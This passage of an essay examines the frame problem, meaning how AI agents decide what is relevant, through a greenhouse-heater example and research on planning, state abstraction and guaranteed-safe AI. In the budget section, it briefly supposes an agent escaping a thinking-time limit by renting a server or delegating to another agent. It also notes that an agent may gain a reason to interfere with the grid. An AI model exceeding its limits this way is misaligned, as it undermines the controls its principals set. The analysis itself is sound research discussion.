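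This regress is a different problem from R2D1's long list, which a faster computer or a better index would help with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, without reading billions of pages one by one. But someone first has to think of searching for those two words. Similarly, the greenhouse agent could quickly retrieve everything it knows about solar storms and heaters, but the index wouldn't help it decide whether to do so tonight.

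Fodor also attacked the law of inertia, the assumption that most things stay the same. He made up a deliberately silly property, being a "fridgeon", which every particle has while his refrigerator is switched on. When he switches it off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a trivial action changes an astronomical number of things. The law therefore holds only if somebody has already chosen sensible properties to track, and logic doesn't determine which properties those are.

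Fodor's case is strongest on what *could* be relevant, and there he seems to be right. It doesn't follow that an agent has to take all of it into account. People constantly overlook consequences, as beginners do at chess, and nobody concludes that they can't think. An agent with limited time can be reasonable and still miss things. Fodor's answer was that human limits may excuse drawing a boundary around what to consider, but don't explain where to draw it. A boundary that is in a good place on most nights is enough for somebody who wants a working greenhouse agent, but it leaves open the philosophical question of how minds find such boundaries.

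### Habits, search and judgement

An agent can avoid sorting facts during a task if somebody has sorted them beforehand. McDermott called one such method the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates only the parts of its description known to have changed. After taking a cup from the cupboard, a robot records where the cup is and doesn't check whether there was a spoon in it. This strategy is fast, and most symbolic AI programs use some variant of it, but the robot will sometimes have the wrong location for the spoon.

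A thermostat is the extreme case of this approach. Its designer decided that it needed only the air temperature, and it can't respond to anything else. Dreyfus criticized Rodney Brooks's robots, which responded directly to their surroundings without a detailed internal description, for a similar limitation. He said that they avoided the frame problem without solving it, because they reacted only to fixed features and not to changes in what those features meant. This may be enough for a greenhouse heater, but the grower who gives the job to a general agent presumably wants some of the flexibility that a thermostat lacks, such as noticing that the door is open.

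An agent can also start from its goal and bring in facts only as the plan needs them. Pollock shows what this saves in *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*. He imagines a table with 300 numbered blocks and a button for each. Pushing a button costs two dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove the block, which earns 100 dollars if it succeeds. Half of the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. The player has 300 chances to push a button and can pay a dollar between pushes to look at the table. Everyone Pollock asked immediately found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look.

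Planners that start by mapping every possible situation can't solve this puzzle. Each of the 300 blocks is on or off the table and greasy or clean, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ situations, or about 10¹⁸⁰. Pollock compares this with an estimate of 10⁷⁸ particles in the universe. Merging situations that differ only in irrelevant ways still leaves 2³⁰⁰. The order of the pushes also doesn't matter, but such a planner has to compare about 10⁶¹⁴ orders to establish that.

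Pollock prefers planners that work locally. They make a small plan for each block, combine the plans, and assume that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts until they find a reason not to. They then look for ways one part could spoil another. In the greenhouse, such an agent would reason backward from the goal of warm air to the heater, and from the heater to the mains. It would never consider the millions of facts that have no connection with these steps.

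But the search for spoilers has no obvious end either. R1 had a good local plan for the battery but needed one more check to notice the bomb on the wagon. From the mains, the greenhouse agent could go on to transformers, ground currents and the Sun, each one step from the last. Pollock says that no existing planner of the kind he favours was adequate, and that it is unclear how such a planner would confirm that its plan is the best. Local search rules out most irrelevant facts with little computation, but the agent still needs a reason to stop at the mains.

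Experienced people seem to stop deliberating without following a rule, and some philosophers think the frame problem arises only if one thinks of the mind as a store of sentences. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the problem as explaining, without appeal to magic, how systems can respond to relevance that changes with context. He and Dreyfus look for the answer in skills that an agent develops by dealing with the world, so that what matters stands out without a search. Dreyfus relied on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work, which describes how past experience shapes patterns of brain activity that sort possible responses. In another proposal, many specialised processes run at the same time, and each can alert the rest to its own subject. All of these accounts are vague about how the processes they describe recognise relevance in a truly new situation.

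Language models offer a practical test of the dispute, because they are neural networks and don't store their knowledge as a list of sentences. For each word in a text, a typical model calculates how much weight to give the words before it, using numbers already set by training. It therefore does a limited amount of work for each word and never has to decide beforehand which stored facts to examine. This removes R2D1's difficulty and stops the regress, because the sorting doesn't depend on a further judgement.

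It is less clear that language models solve Fodor's problem. Before they existed, some philosophers had already argued that the frame problem also arises for neural networks, and a network's weights can be wrong. Knowing that billions of trained numbers produced a sensible answer also does little to explain how relevance works. Hamlet's problem returns when a model reasons at length in writing before it acts. After a paragraph about the heater, it can write one about the mains and then one about transformers, and something has to determine when it stops. Training may well teach it to stop at a sensible place, but no argument about the network's structure can settle how reliably it will.

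### Small worlds

The statistician L. J. Savage, whose 1954 book is a foundation of expected-utility theory, thought the theory had a limited range. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, retells the two proverbs Savage used to explain this. In a small world, one can always look before one leaps, but in a large world, one can cross some bridges only when one comes to them.

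To look before it leaps, an agent needs a complete list of the states the world might be in and an idea of what each action would lead to in each of them. A small world gets such a list by merging states. For the greenhouse, "the power fails" could be one state, although it covers everything from a tripped switch to a continental blackout. If B stands for a merged state, w for the detailed states inside it, a for an action and U for the score, the merged calculation gives the right answer when

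U(a, B) = Σ P(w | B) · U(a, w), summed over every w in B.

The agent has to use the average result of its action over everything it has merged. With the earlier odds of power cuts and €2,000 worth of seedlings, a battery that lasts through local cuts but not through storm outages is worth €2 a night. An agent that merges the two kinds of outage and assumes the battery always works will overestimate its value by a fifth of a cent. This small world is excellent for the seedlings, since an error that small wouldn't change any sensible decision about a battery.

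However, somebody had to leave the small world and estimate the risk of a storm to calculate the size of that error. This is the main argument for restricting expected-utility reasoning to small worlds. The method is sound within the list of states, but it can't show that the list is good enough. Learning alone doesn't solve this, because an agent that follows Bayes's rule only shifts probability between the states on its list, and a state that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. Cromwell's Rule, which keeps probabilities away from zero, helps only with states the agent has thought of. An agent with no state for solar storms couldn't treat the northern lights over the greenhouse as evidence of one. It can add a state called "something else", but then it has to guess what a battery would be worth in that state.

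Naudé concludes that expected-utility theory confines AI systems to small worlds, and that worries about their alignment with human values may therefore be somewhat less urgent. His examples in March 2023 were chatbots and search engines, but developers have since let language models browse, buy things and run programs. The theory still applies only to small worlds, but an agent using it can act outside them. The greenhouse agent can include four causes of failure in its calculation and then order a generator in a world that contains many more. This could be worse than open-ended reasoning, because dangers missing from the agent's list wouldn't lower its confidence.

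### A tractor and a heater in the same storm

An agent can't assume that a subject is irrelevant because it is remote from its task. For example, the computer that moves the control surfaces of an Airbus A320 has a very narrow task, yet a radiation warning in November 2025 led to the recall of about 6,000 aircraft.

The chance of such a fault was far too small to affect any decision by the pilot of a single flight, but the fault was urgent for the manufacturer because of the size of the fleet. Suppose a fault of this kind makes an aircraft pitch down once in 10 million flights, and 6,000 aircraft make four flights a day (these figures are invented). They make almost nine million flights a year, so the manufacturer should expect nearly one accident of this kind every year.

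The repair is much the same whether the Sun or a cosmic ray caused the incident behind the warning, because a flight computer that can survive a flipped bit can do so wherever the particle came from. The computer's designers need to consider the corrupted data, but they can leave most of the astronomy to others.

In the second case the Sun was certainly responsible. On 10 May 2024 the strongest magnetic storm in two decades reached the Earth while farmers in the American Midwest were planting maize. Many modern tractors steer by satellite and keep their rows to within a few centimetres. They correct their satellite signals using a receiver at a known place on the ground, which works as long as the upper atmosphere delays the signals in much the same way at both places. The storm disturbed the upper atmosphere so unevenly that the corrections became useless, and many farmers had to stop during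 some of the most valuable days of their year. Some who carried on risked crooked rows, which would cause trouble months later when other machines followed the lines the tractor had recorded.

Power grids largely kept working through the same storm, so an electric heater in a greenhouse next to one of those fields would have stayed on all night. An agent running that heater would have been right to ignore the Sun. The agent in the tractor would not, although its job was also small and agricultural and the storm was just as far away, because the tractor depended on a signal that crosses the upper atmosphere and on accuracy to a few centimetres. A farmer steering an older tractor by eye could have kept planting.

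An agent can use this without studying the Sun, by asking what its plan depends on and what it would do if that failed. The greenhouse agent then concludes that the mains may fail, and it doesn't need to go through the causes unless they call for different remedies. It needs to distinguish a storm that might cut the power for nine hours from a tripped switch only if it could do something about a nine-hour outage. This gives Pollock's local search a fairly natural place to stop, but it relies on somebody having noticed the dependence, and most people in a field wouldn't notice that the tractor relies on a calm upper atmosphere.

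### Can a proof cover what its model leaves out?

Some researchers hope to establish beforehand that an agent can't do serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. The verifier may produce a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

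Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. The model doesn't have to describe the whole world, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting. This is reasonable, but it raises the same problem R2D1 failed to solve. To confirm that a model meets the requirement, somebody has to know which effects are relevant, including any the model leaves out.

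Dalrymple and colleagues' partial answer is to make the model deliberately too cautious where knowledge is poor. For example, suppose the greenhouse's specification is that the air never drops to 5 °C.

| What the model allows | What one could prove | Storm outages |
|---|---|---|
| The mains always works | The heater alone is enough | Not covered |
| The mains may fail at any time, once a night, for up to 12 hours | The heater and a 12-hour battery are enough | Covered up to 12 hours |
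| The mains may fail at any time, for any length of time | No battery is enough | Covered, but there is no guarantee |

The model in the middle row covers an outage like the one in Québec, which lasted more than nine hours, though it contains nothing about the Sun. A proof can cover a phenomenon that its model doesn't name, as long as the model allows for the effects. Critics who object that nobody can simulate the whole world overlook this. But the table also shows that a model that allows for everything usually supports no useful proof. The 12-hour limit is an assumption about the grid, and mathematics inside the model can't confirm it.

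Effects that reach the agent by a route nobody modelled are harder to rule out. All three rows assume that the controller carries out its program correctly, so a flipped bit could make the conclusion proved in the middle row false even while the mains works perfectly. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which gave them good grounds to expect that no bug in the program would cause a crash. A short circuit or a faulty transistor could still have caused one, because the proof did not cover the hardware. Critics of guaranteed safety expect a much wider gap of this kind wherever an AI system deals with people, living things or whole economies.

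Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000 per night, the minimum probability that the grower's proof holds is 99 per cent for ten nights but only about 69 per cent for a year. The formula usefully shows how quickly a guarantee weakens over time. Its weak point is ε, which has to include the chance of events that nobody has imagined. For example, the engineers of the A320 would presumably have given a low figure for ε before October 2025.

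They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This seems too quick, because causing a blackout requires a model of only one way to do it, while proving that no blackout will happen requires a model that covers every way. Their best reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in a formal model these are at least written down where others can check them. Trusting an agent because it has passed many tests also means assuming that future conditions will resemble the test conditions, and nobody may have noticed that assumption. The critics could accept all of this and still dislike the word "guaranteed", which suggests to most people that somebody has dealt with the unknowns too.

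The two sides agree more about what to do after the proof. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a model can predict well and still be a poor basis for safety, because it may not represent the conditions under which its predictions hold. A car tested in clear weather must detect when the weather is no longer clear and determine how that affects safe driving. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want people to be able to monitor the relevant parts of a world model while the system runs.

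A monitor of this kind can detect that an assumption has failed without identifying the cause. A tractor can detect that its satellite positions no longer agree, even if nothing in it represents the Sun, and stop in the field until they do. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it needs a second computer or a pilot who can take over at once. The greenhouse agent can detect that the heater has gone off and message the grower, which helps if she reads the message before morning and the neighbour has a key.

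## How do planners and learning agents leave things out?

An agent with a fixed description of the world doesn't have to judge whether anything missing from that description is relevant, because a designer or a training process has already made that judgment, well or badly. Some simplification is unavoidable, since an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it (Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency*, 2019). For simple settings, computer scientists have worked out exactly what an agent can leave out without acting any worse.

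### Merging states

Much of this work starts from a Markov decision process, which describes a task by its states, the actions, the probability of each next state and the reward for each step. These probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier states or actions.

State abstraction simplifies such a description by merging states that the task need not distinguish. Two nights in the greenhouse that differ only in the colour of the neighbour's car can become one state. According to *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), Li, Walsh and Littman defined five types of merging in 2006, and one of their core results is that merging by exact criteria loses no value. The strictest of the five allows the agent to merge states s₁ and s₂ if, for every action a and every merged group of states B,

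R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), summed over every s′ in B.

Each action must bring the same reward from both states and must be equally likely to lead from either one into any given group. States that differ only in the car's colour easily meet this condition. States that differ in the type of rock under the power lines meet it only if the rock doesn't affect the chance of a blackout.

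A looser type compares only the final result. If Q*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect when it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, it can merge two states when

Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a.

This merges more states, since two nights may unfold differently as long as their totals agree. But an agent usually has to solve the full task to calculate Q*, and by then it no longer needs the simplification. The strict type avoids solving the task first but requires a complete model of it. Both conditions are therefore more useful to a designer who will reuse the result on thousands of nights than to an agent deciding what to consider this evening.

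Exact equality is also rare in practice. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* extends both types to states that are only nearly alike and gives limits on how much the agent can lose.

### What the agent can't control

The agent can't influence the Sun, which may look like a good enough reason to leave it out. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, show when this is correct. They split the state into a part x that the agent's actions cannot influence, called exogenous, and a remaining part e. The split is valid if

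P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a),

so x develops by itself, while e may depend on everything. Suppose the reward is also the sum of one term that depends only on x and another that may depend on x, e and the action. If h is the number of steps left, m the average reward and γ a discount on later rewards, the value of the best plan then splits in the same way:

V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h)

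V_exo(x; h) = m_exo(x) + γ E[V_exo(x′; h − 1)]

V_end(e, x; h) = maxₐ { m_end(e, x, a) + γ E[V_end(e′, x′; h − 1)] }

The second line contains no action, so nothing the agent does can change it. Dietterich and colleagues prove that the best policy for the third line is also best for the whole task, so the agent can drop the second line and solve only the third. But x still appears in the third line. An exogenous fact can affect what the agent should do, and when it does, the agent has to keep it in the problem.

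Suppose the greenhouse has an electric heater and a gas heater, and the agent has to commit to one at dusk. The electric heater costs €1 a night to run and the gas heater costs €3, while the seedlings are worth €2,000. The grower also keeps a temperature record worth €50 a night, which she receives by satellite. All figures are invented.

| Night | Score with electric heater | Score with gas heater | Better choice |
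|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | −1 | −3 | Electric |
| Storm breaks the satellite link | −51 | −53 | Electric |
| Storm cuts the mains | −2,001 | −3 | Gas |

The storm that breaks the satellite link lowers both scores by €50, so that loss belongs in V_exo and the agent can ignore it. The storm that cuts the mains changes which heater is better, so its effect belongs in V_end. The agent controls neither storm, and both could come from the same eruption.

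How much the agent loses by leaving out the second storm depends on how often that storm happens. At one storm in a million nights, a perfect warning would be worth about €0.002 a night, much as in the generator example. Without a warning, the agent should choose the electric heater every night unless the chance of a storm exceeds one in 1,000. The criteria for merging states don't depend on how often a state occurs. They compare states one by one, and a warned night is far too different from a quiet night to merge, however rare the warning is. A designer who cares about the average result could reasonably merge them anyway.

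Dietterich and colleagues mainly wanted agents to learn faster. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards, and uncontrollable events make it hard to tell which actions helped. Their motivating case was a mobile-phone network in which a program sets the signal level at which users may switch to another frequency. The reward falls as more customers have slow connections, and the number who do depends heavily on how many people are using their phones. Their algorithms search records of past steps for combinations of measurements whose next values can be predicted just as well without knowing the action or the rest of the state. They then estimate how much of the reward those measurements explain, and train the agent on the remaining reward.

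In a simulation built from five days of data from 105 network cells, agents trained this way settled on a policy after 165 steps. An agent trained on the full reward had by then made 73 per cent of the same improvement and needed another 90 steps to catch up. The split doesn't always help, because sometimes the two parts of the reward cancel out each other's fluctuations. It reduces the noise only if

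Var(exogenous total) > −2 · Cov(exogenous total, remaining total).

Dietterich and colleagues built a test that violates this condition, with 0.235 on the left side and 0.388 on the right. As they predicted, an agent given the true split learned more slowly. Their own algorithms found some further exogenous variation that the researchers hadn't noticed, and so matched ordinary learning.

In all of these experiments, the agents could still see the entire state and the algorithms removed only part of the reward, which is a fairly safe way to leave things out. An agent that learned what to ignore from a few hundred quiet nights in the greenhouse would have no evidence about storms, so it couldn't tell a storm that breaks a satellite link from one that cuts the power.

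### Learning to ignore distractions

An agent that learns from camera images faces a similar problem on a larger scale, since most of what moves in an image may have nothing to do with its job. In *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021), Efroni, Misra and colleagues train a model to work out which actions the agent took from what it saw before and afterwards. Leaves moving outside the window don't help with this, so the model doesn't need to track them. The data required grows with the number of states the agent can control but not with the number of distractors, provided that the controllable part behaves almost predictably.

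This is a strong result for moving leaves, but the same training would be a poor way to decide whether to keep a storm warning. The warning doesn't reveal which switch the agent pressed, so the model would discard it even if the choice of heater depended on it. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that distractors have no effect on the part of the world the agent controls, and a solar storm that cuts the mains does affect it.

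### Which observations could help?

To decide whether a fact such as a storm warning could help, a designer doesn't need to know any probabilities. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The diagram also includes the agent's decision, with an arrow into it from everything the agent observes, and its score. For the choice of heater, it might look like this:

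website test → alert ← solar storm → mains failure → temperature → score

heater choice → temperature

The alert appears on a space-weather site, which sometimes also posts test alerts. To check whether a fact could help the agent, we add an arrow from that fact to the decision, then look for an open path from the fact to the score, treating the decision and everything else the agent observes as known. A path is closed if it passes through a known link in a chain of causes or a known common cause. Where two arrows on the path point to the same thing, as they do at the alert, the path is closed unless the agent observes that thing or one of its effects.

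| What the agent already observes | New fact | Could it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Is there a solar storm? | Yes, through the mains |
| Whether the mains will fail tonight | Is there a solar storm? | No, the known fact closes the path |
| Nothing | Is the website running a test? | No |
| The alert | Is the website running a test? | Yes, a test would explain the alert |

The second row is a precise version of the idea that an agent can watch its mains supply and ignore the Sun. It also shows that this idea assumes a lot, because a voltmeter read at dusk measures the mains only at that moment, and a storm could still cut the power at midnight. In that case the path stays open and a weather forecast could help.

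The last row is more surprising. The website's test schedule doesn't affect the seedlings, and an agent that never visits the site can ignore it. But an agent that has read an alert has a reason to find out about the schedule. Reading about a remote subject can therefore make other remote facts worth knowing, which may be how an agent goes from one web page about the Sun to another.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can do better than theirs. Any fact it excludes has no value whatever the probabilities are, and any fact it doesn't exclude would help under some set of probabilities.

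They also distinguish between learning a fact and responding to it. In one example, a university program predicts students' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race influences which school a student attends, so the program's best predictions change with race, even though learning a student's race wouldn't improve them once it knows the school. Similarly, an agent that switches to gas whenever the utility predicts an outage will respond to solar storms without representing the Sun.

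Under a related test, an agent could have a reason to control something only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the score. No such path goes through the solar storm, so the agent may have a reason to read about storms but none to try to change them. If the agent can also telephone the utility about its transformers, the designer has to add an arrow from the decision to the mains, and the agent may then have a reason to interfere with the grid.

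The test covers a single decision, requires a correct diagram and doesn't measure how much a fact would help. A one-in-a-million chance of a storm passes the test just as tonight's frost forecast does. A designer can use the test to rule out facts that have no open path to the score, but a great many facts would remain in a sufficiently detailed diagram of the world.

### Pruning a large model

An agent that does many jobs needs a description of the world that covers all of them, but most of that description will be useless for any particular job. *Task Scoping* (Kumar, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that cuts it down to what one goal needs before the agent starts to plan. The full description must list the facts that can change and the actions, with each action's requirements and effects.

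In the greenhouse, the algorithm would start with the goal of warm air and keep only the actions that change the air temperature, such as switching on a heater. It then checks what those actions require, such as a live mains supply for the electric heater. If the mains is live at the start and none of the kept actions could affect it, the algorithm assumes it will stay live and leaves it out of the model. If running the heater could blow a fuse, the algorithm adds the fuse and repeats the process. It stops when it finds nothing more to add, and the finished model leaves out the actions for ordering compost and watering the plants.

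What is relevant here depends on where the agent starts. In the paper's main example, an agent in a playroom frightens a monkey by throwing a ball at a bell, which works only while music is playing. The room's thermostat never matters. The lights matter only if the music is off, because the agent needs light to press the button that starts the music.

Kumar and colleagues prove that every plan in the reduced model works in the full one, and that the reduced model still contains a best plan if one exists. Checking this takes far less work than searching for a plan, because the effort grows roughly with the number of facts times the number of action rules, whereas the number of possible states multiplies with each added fact. They tested the algorithm on planning competition problems and a simplified version of the video game Minecraft.

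| Problem | Planning time without pruning | Pruning and planning |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, make a bed | 3,450 seconds | 212 seconds |
| Minecraft, dye wool | 168 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Satellite, problem 7 | 689 seconds | 105 seconds |
| Gripper, problem 6 | 52 seconds | 49 seconds |
| DriverLog, problem 15 | 10.6 seconds | 13.4 seconds |

For the bed, the number of states fell from about 10¹³⁵ to 10²⁸. The DriverLog problem took longer because pruning used more time than it saved. The competition problems contain little irrelevant material, so the researchers added some to four of the five sets, including Satellite and DriverLog. Some of the gains there came from pruning what they had added. A model that serves many tasks would probably contain a lot of irrelevant material anyway, as the Minecraft model did.

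The proofs assume that the description is complete and that every action has a definite result. A solar storm is neither an action nor a definite result. In the greenhouse, the algorithm would drop the mains supply from the description because the agent can't switch it off, and the planner would then rely on the electric heater as if it were certain to work. That plan is right on almost every night, but the algorithm arrives at it by treating the mains as permanent, much as a logical rule does when nobody has listed blackouts among the causes of a cold heater. It doesn't compare the risk of a blackout with the computation needed to consider one.

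Other researchers train a program to predict which objects a plan will need. Such programs can be very fast, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, but they offer no guarantee. When planning fails, they add more objects.

Planning is harder for a robot in a kitchen, because objects get in each other's way. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, point out that the right action depends on more than the obvious things. To put a box of sugar in the pantry, a robot may have to rearrange a shelf, and it shouldn't put anything down in front of the pantry door before opening it. They conclude that an abstract plan for such work generally can't ignore the properties of the objects. It would therefore be a mistake to leave out every object with no obvious connection to sugar. An algorithm that follows the requirements of each action would keep the shelf and the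 door, but only if somebody had written those requirements down.

### How people simplify a maze

People also seem to simplify a problem before they solve it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, describe this as choosing a set c of causes and effects to think about. They score each set by

value of c = U(plan made with c) − number of items in c,

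where U measures how well the plan works in the real task, including everything the person ignored. Their example is someone who plans to drag a coffee table across a living room, forgets about the couch and then trips over it.

To test this, they asked people to move a dot through on-screen mazes to a goal. Each maze contained seven blue obstacles, and people lost one point per step. Under the formula, an obstacle is worth thinking about if ignoring it would add more than one step on average. In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. People generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula included. The result was similar when the obstacles disappeared before people started to move, which forced them to plan the whole route first.

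To test whether people simply remember whatever lies near their path, the researchers designed mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. They then showed 78 people two possible obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The formula predicted how often people were right and how confident they were.

The researchers used two more groups to test other explanations. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. Another group of 80 followed a trail of crumbs along a route somebody else had taken, so they made the same moves without planning them. After accounting for both groups' answers, the researchers found that the formula still helped explain what the planners remembered. In another version, people saw only the start and the goal at first and had to move the mouse over an obstacle to reveal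 it. They looked more often, and for longer, at the obstacles the formula included. The formula also ranked first or second among 11 predictors on all nine measures.

This is good evidence that people leave out details that don't affect their route, but weaker evidence about how they do it. Ho and colleagues calculated their predictions by planning a route with every possible set of obstacles. Seven obstacles give only 128 sets, but each additional obstacle doubles the number. The researchers say they don't regard this calculation as a description of what happens in people's heads, and they leave open how people find good simplifications.

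In most of the experiments, people could also see the whole maze. They had to ignore only a few blue shapes, whereas someone looking after a greenhouse has to leave out a vast number of things that aren't in front of her. The maze experiments therefore don't show whether people avoid the regress of judging what is relevant.

### A robot at a breakfast buffet

*Robotic system zeroes in on objects most relevant for helping humans* (2025) describes a comparable filter, called Relevance, that MIT engineers built for robots that help people. It works in four phases. First, programs continuously recognise objects, actions and keywords from camera and microphone input. Second, the system periodically checks whether anything important is happening, such as a person arriving. If so, in the third phase it estimates what the person wants to do, picks the types of object most likely to help, and then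 picks particular objects of those types. Finally, the robot plans a movement and hands the objects over.

The team tested this with a robot arm at a simulated conference breakfast. When someone reached for a can of coffee, the robot fetched milk and a stir stick. According to MIT, the robot predicted people's objectives with 90 per cent accuracy and the relevant objects with 96 per cent accuracy, and had over 60 per cent fewer collisions than without the method. The team's paper, *Relevance-driven Decision Making for Safer and More Efficient Human Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Huang and Youcef-Toumi, 2024), qualifies the two accuracies, giving them as averages of "up to" 0.90 and 0.96.

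Their companion paper, *Relevance for Human Robot Collaboration* (2024), reports simulations of a related method. About the objects in a scene, 99 per cent of those the method marked as relevant were relevant, and it found 94 per cent of all the relevant ones. It cut planning time by about 80 per cent on a cereal-making task and reduced the number of questions the robot had to ask by about 81 per cent.

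These savings are useful, and the periodic check is a sensible way to avoid detailed reasoning when a room is empty. But the system chooses among objects it can already see and recognise, based on which things usually go with an activity. It links milk to coffee because people usually put milk in coffee. A heater isn't usually associated with the Sun, so a similar filter would almost certainly leave out space weather, even in the rare case where it mattered. Missing six relevant objects in 100 matters little when making breakfast, but missing even one can be serious if, as with Dennett's robot, that object is a bomb.

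### Must a capable agent have a broad world model?

All of these methods shrink an agent's description of the world, but good agents arguably need a large one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can reach a wide range of goals must have learned to predict its surroundings, even if its developers never gave it a world model.

The goals in their theorem are sequences of smaller goals, or a choice between such sequences. One example is a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to choose the option that is more likely to succeed, so its choice reveals something about what it has learned. By giving an agent many choices of this kind, one can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent handles sequences of up to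 n goals, and its chance of success is never below 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate improves as the agent handles longer sequences or fails less often. Richens and colleagues also tested this on small random worlds with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the estimate's average error still fell with longer sequences at about the predicted rate.

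The formula permits much larger errors, relative to an event's probability, when the event is rare. Suppose the heater breaks on one night in 100, a storm cuts the mains on one night in a million, and the agent makes no avoidable mistakes (δ = 0). For the heater, the permitted error falls to the probability itself once the agent can handle sequences of about 200 goals. For the storm, this takes about two million goals, or roughly 5,500 years at one a night. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions for any realistic job and still be completely wrong about the storm. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that is imperfect, or that plans only a limited distance ahead, needn't learn every low-probability transition.

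They also prove that agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action don't need to learn a world model. A thermostat is roughly this kind of agent, but an agent that has to order gas several days before a frost is not, because it plans over several steps.

The theorem's other assumptions fit the greenhouse badly. It requires an agent that sees the full state of a finite world, where the probabilities never change and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. But heaters wear out, which changes the probabilities, and dead seedlings stay dead unless the agent buys new ones. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't see everything. More basically, the theorem covers only the states in the description it starts from. If that description contains the temperature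 and the mains but not the Sun, the theorem implies that the agent must learn how the mains behaves, but not that it must learn any solar physics.

An agent trained for one goal in one greenhouse is thus mostly outside the theorem. An earlier result may apply to it more directly. According to Richens and colleagues' summary, Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its surroundings must have learned a model of causes and effects. Such an agent could have a single goal, as the greenhouse agent does, and the greenhouse agent has to cope with changes such as power cuts, broken heaters and perhaps a move to another greenhouse.

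An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to cope with new goals. Suppose that cold air and condensation on the glass always appear together in a greenhouse. An agent given new goals there could predict both without knowing which causes the other. But if somebody installed glass that never mists over, an agent that had treated dry glass as the cause of warm air would leave the heater off. An agent that copes with changes still only has to understand the ones it can handle. If these include power cuts, it must know what a power cut does to a heater, but not what causes one.

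Neither theorem shows that a narrow agent has to take the Sun into account. They apply more naturally to a general agent that is looking after a greenhouse. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that different models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. A general agent has many possible tasks, and a great deal of the world is useful for at least one of them.

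However, Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, and do not claim that the agent uses it to plan. An agent can therefore have a broad model and a narrow plan, as Kumar and colleagues' Minecraft agent does. Moving from one to the other at the right moment remains difficult. An agent that treats "the power fails" as a single state has to notice when it needs a more detailed description. Demski and Garrabrant list moving between levels of description as an open problem for agents that are smaller than their world.

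## Can a task be stated so that remote considerations stop paying?

The grower's order left out an end date, a spending limit, a required level of certainty and any restriction on methods. Researchers have proposed ways to supply each of these, some by changing the agent's objective and others by changing how it searches for a plan. In the greenhouse, a proposal should leave the agent no reason to prepare for a solar storm on an ordinary night, but it shouldn't make the agent overlook something that matters.

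### An end date and a budget

The grower could write a longer sentence: "Keep the seedlings above 5 °C for ten nights, spend at most €20, and think about it for at most ten minutes a night." This supplies the end date and limits money and effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote Arbital's page on the open problems of limited tasks, would also limit the knowledge a task needs. He gives this advice in a list of design principles for a limited AI system. The list comes from a work of fiction, though alignment researchers have discussed it seriously. It applies such limits to every step of the agent's reasoning. For example, the agent should look for ten members of a category instead of all of them, and stop thinking once it finds a workable plan or five minutes have passed.

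A spending limit is probably the most useful of these for the grower, because her bank can enforce it. With €20, the agent can't buy a second heater for €50 or rent a generator. But a budget gives it no reason to stop before the money runs out. An agent that ranks plans by their chance of success would use the full €20 and all ten minutes. After checking the heater and the door, it might well use the last few minutes to check a solar forecast. The main benefit of a budget is that it keeps this kind of extra effort harmless.

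Limits on effort are harder to enforce. An agent allowed to think for only ten minutes could rent a server to work all night, or ask another agent to do the planning. Limiting it to considering ten causes of failure helps only if it starts with the likely ones. A language model could easily list solar storms early, since people write more about dramatic blackouts than about greenhouse doors.

### Sure enough

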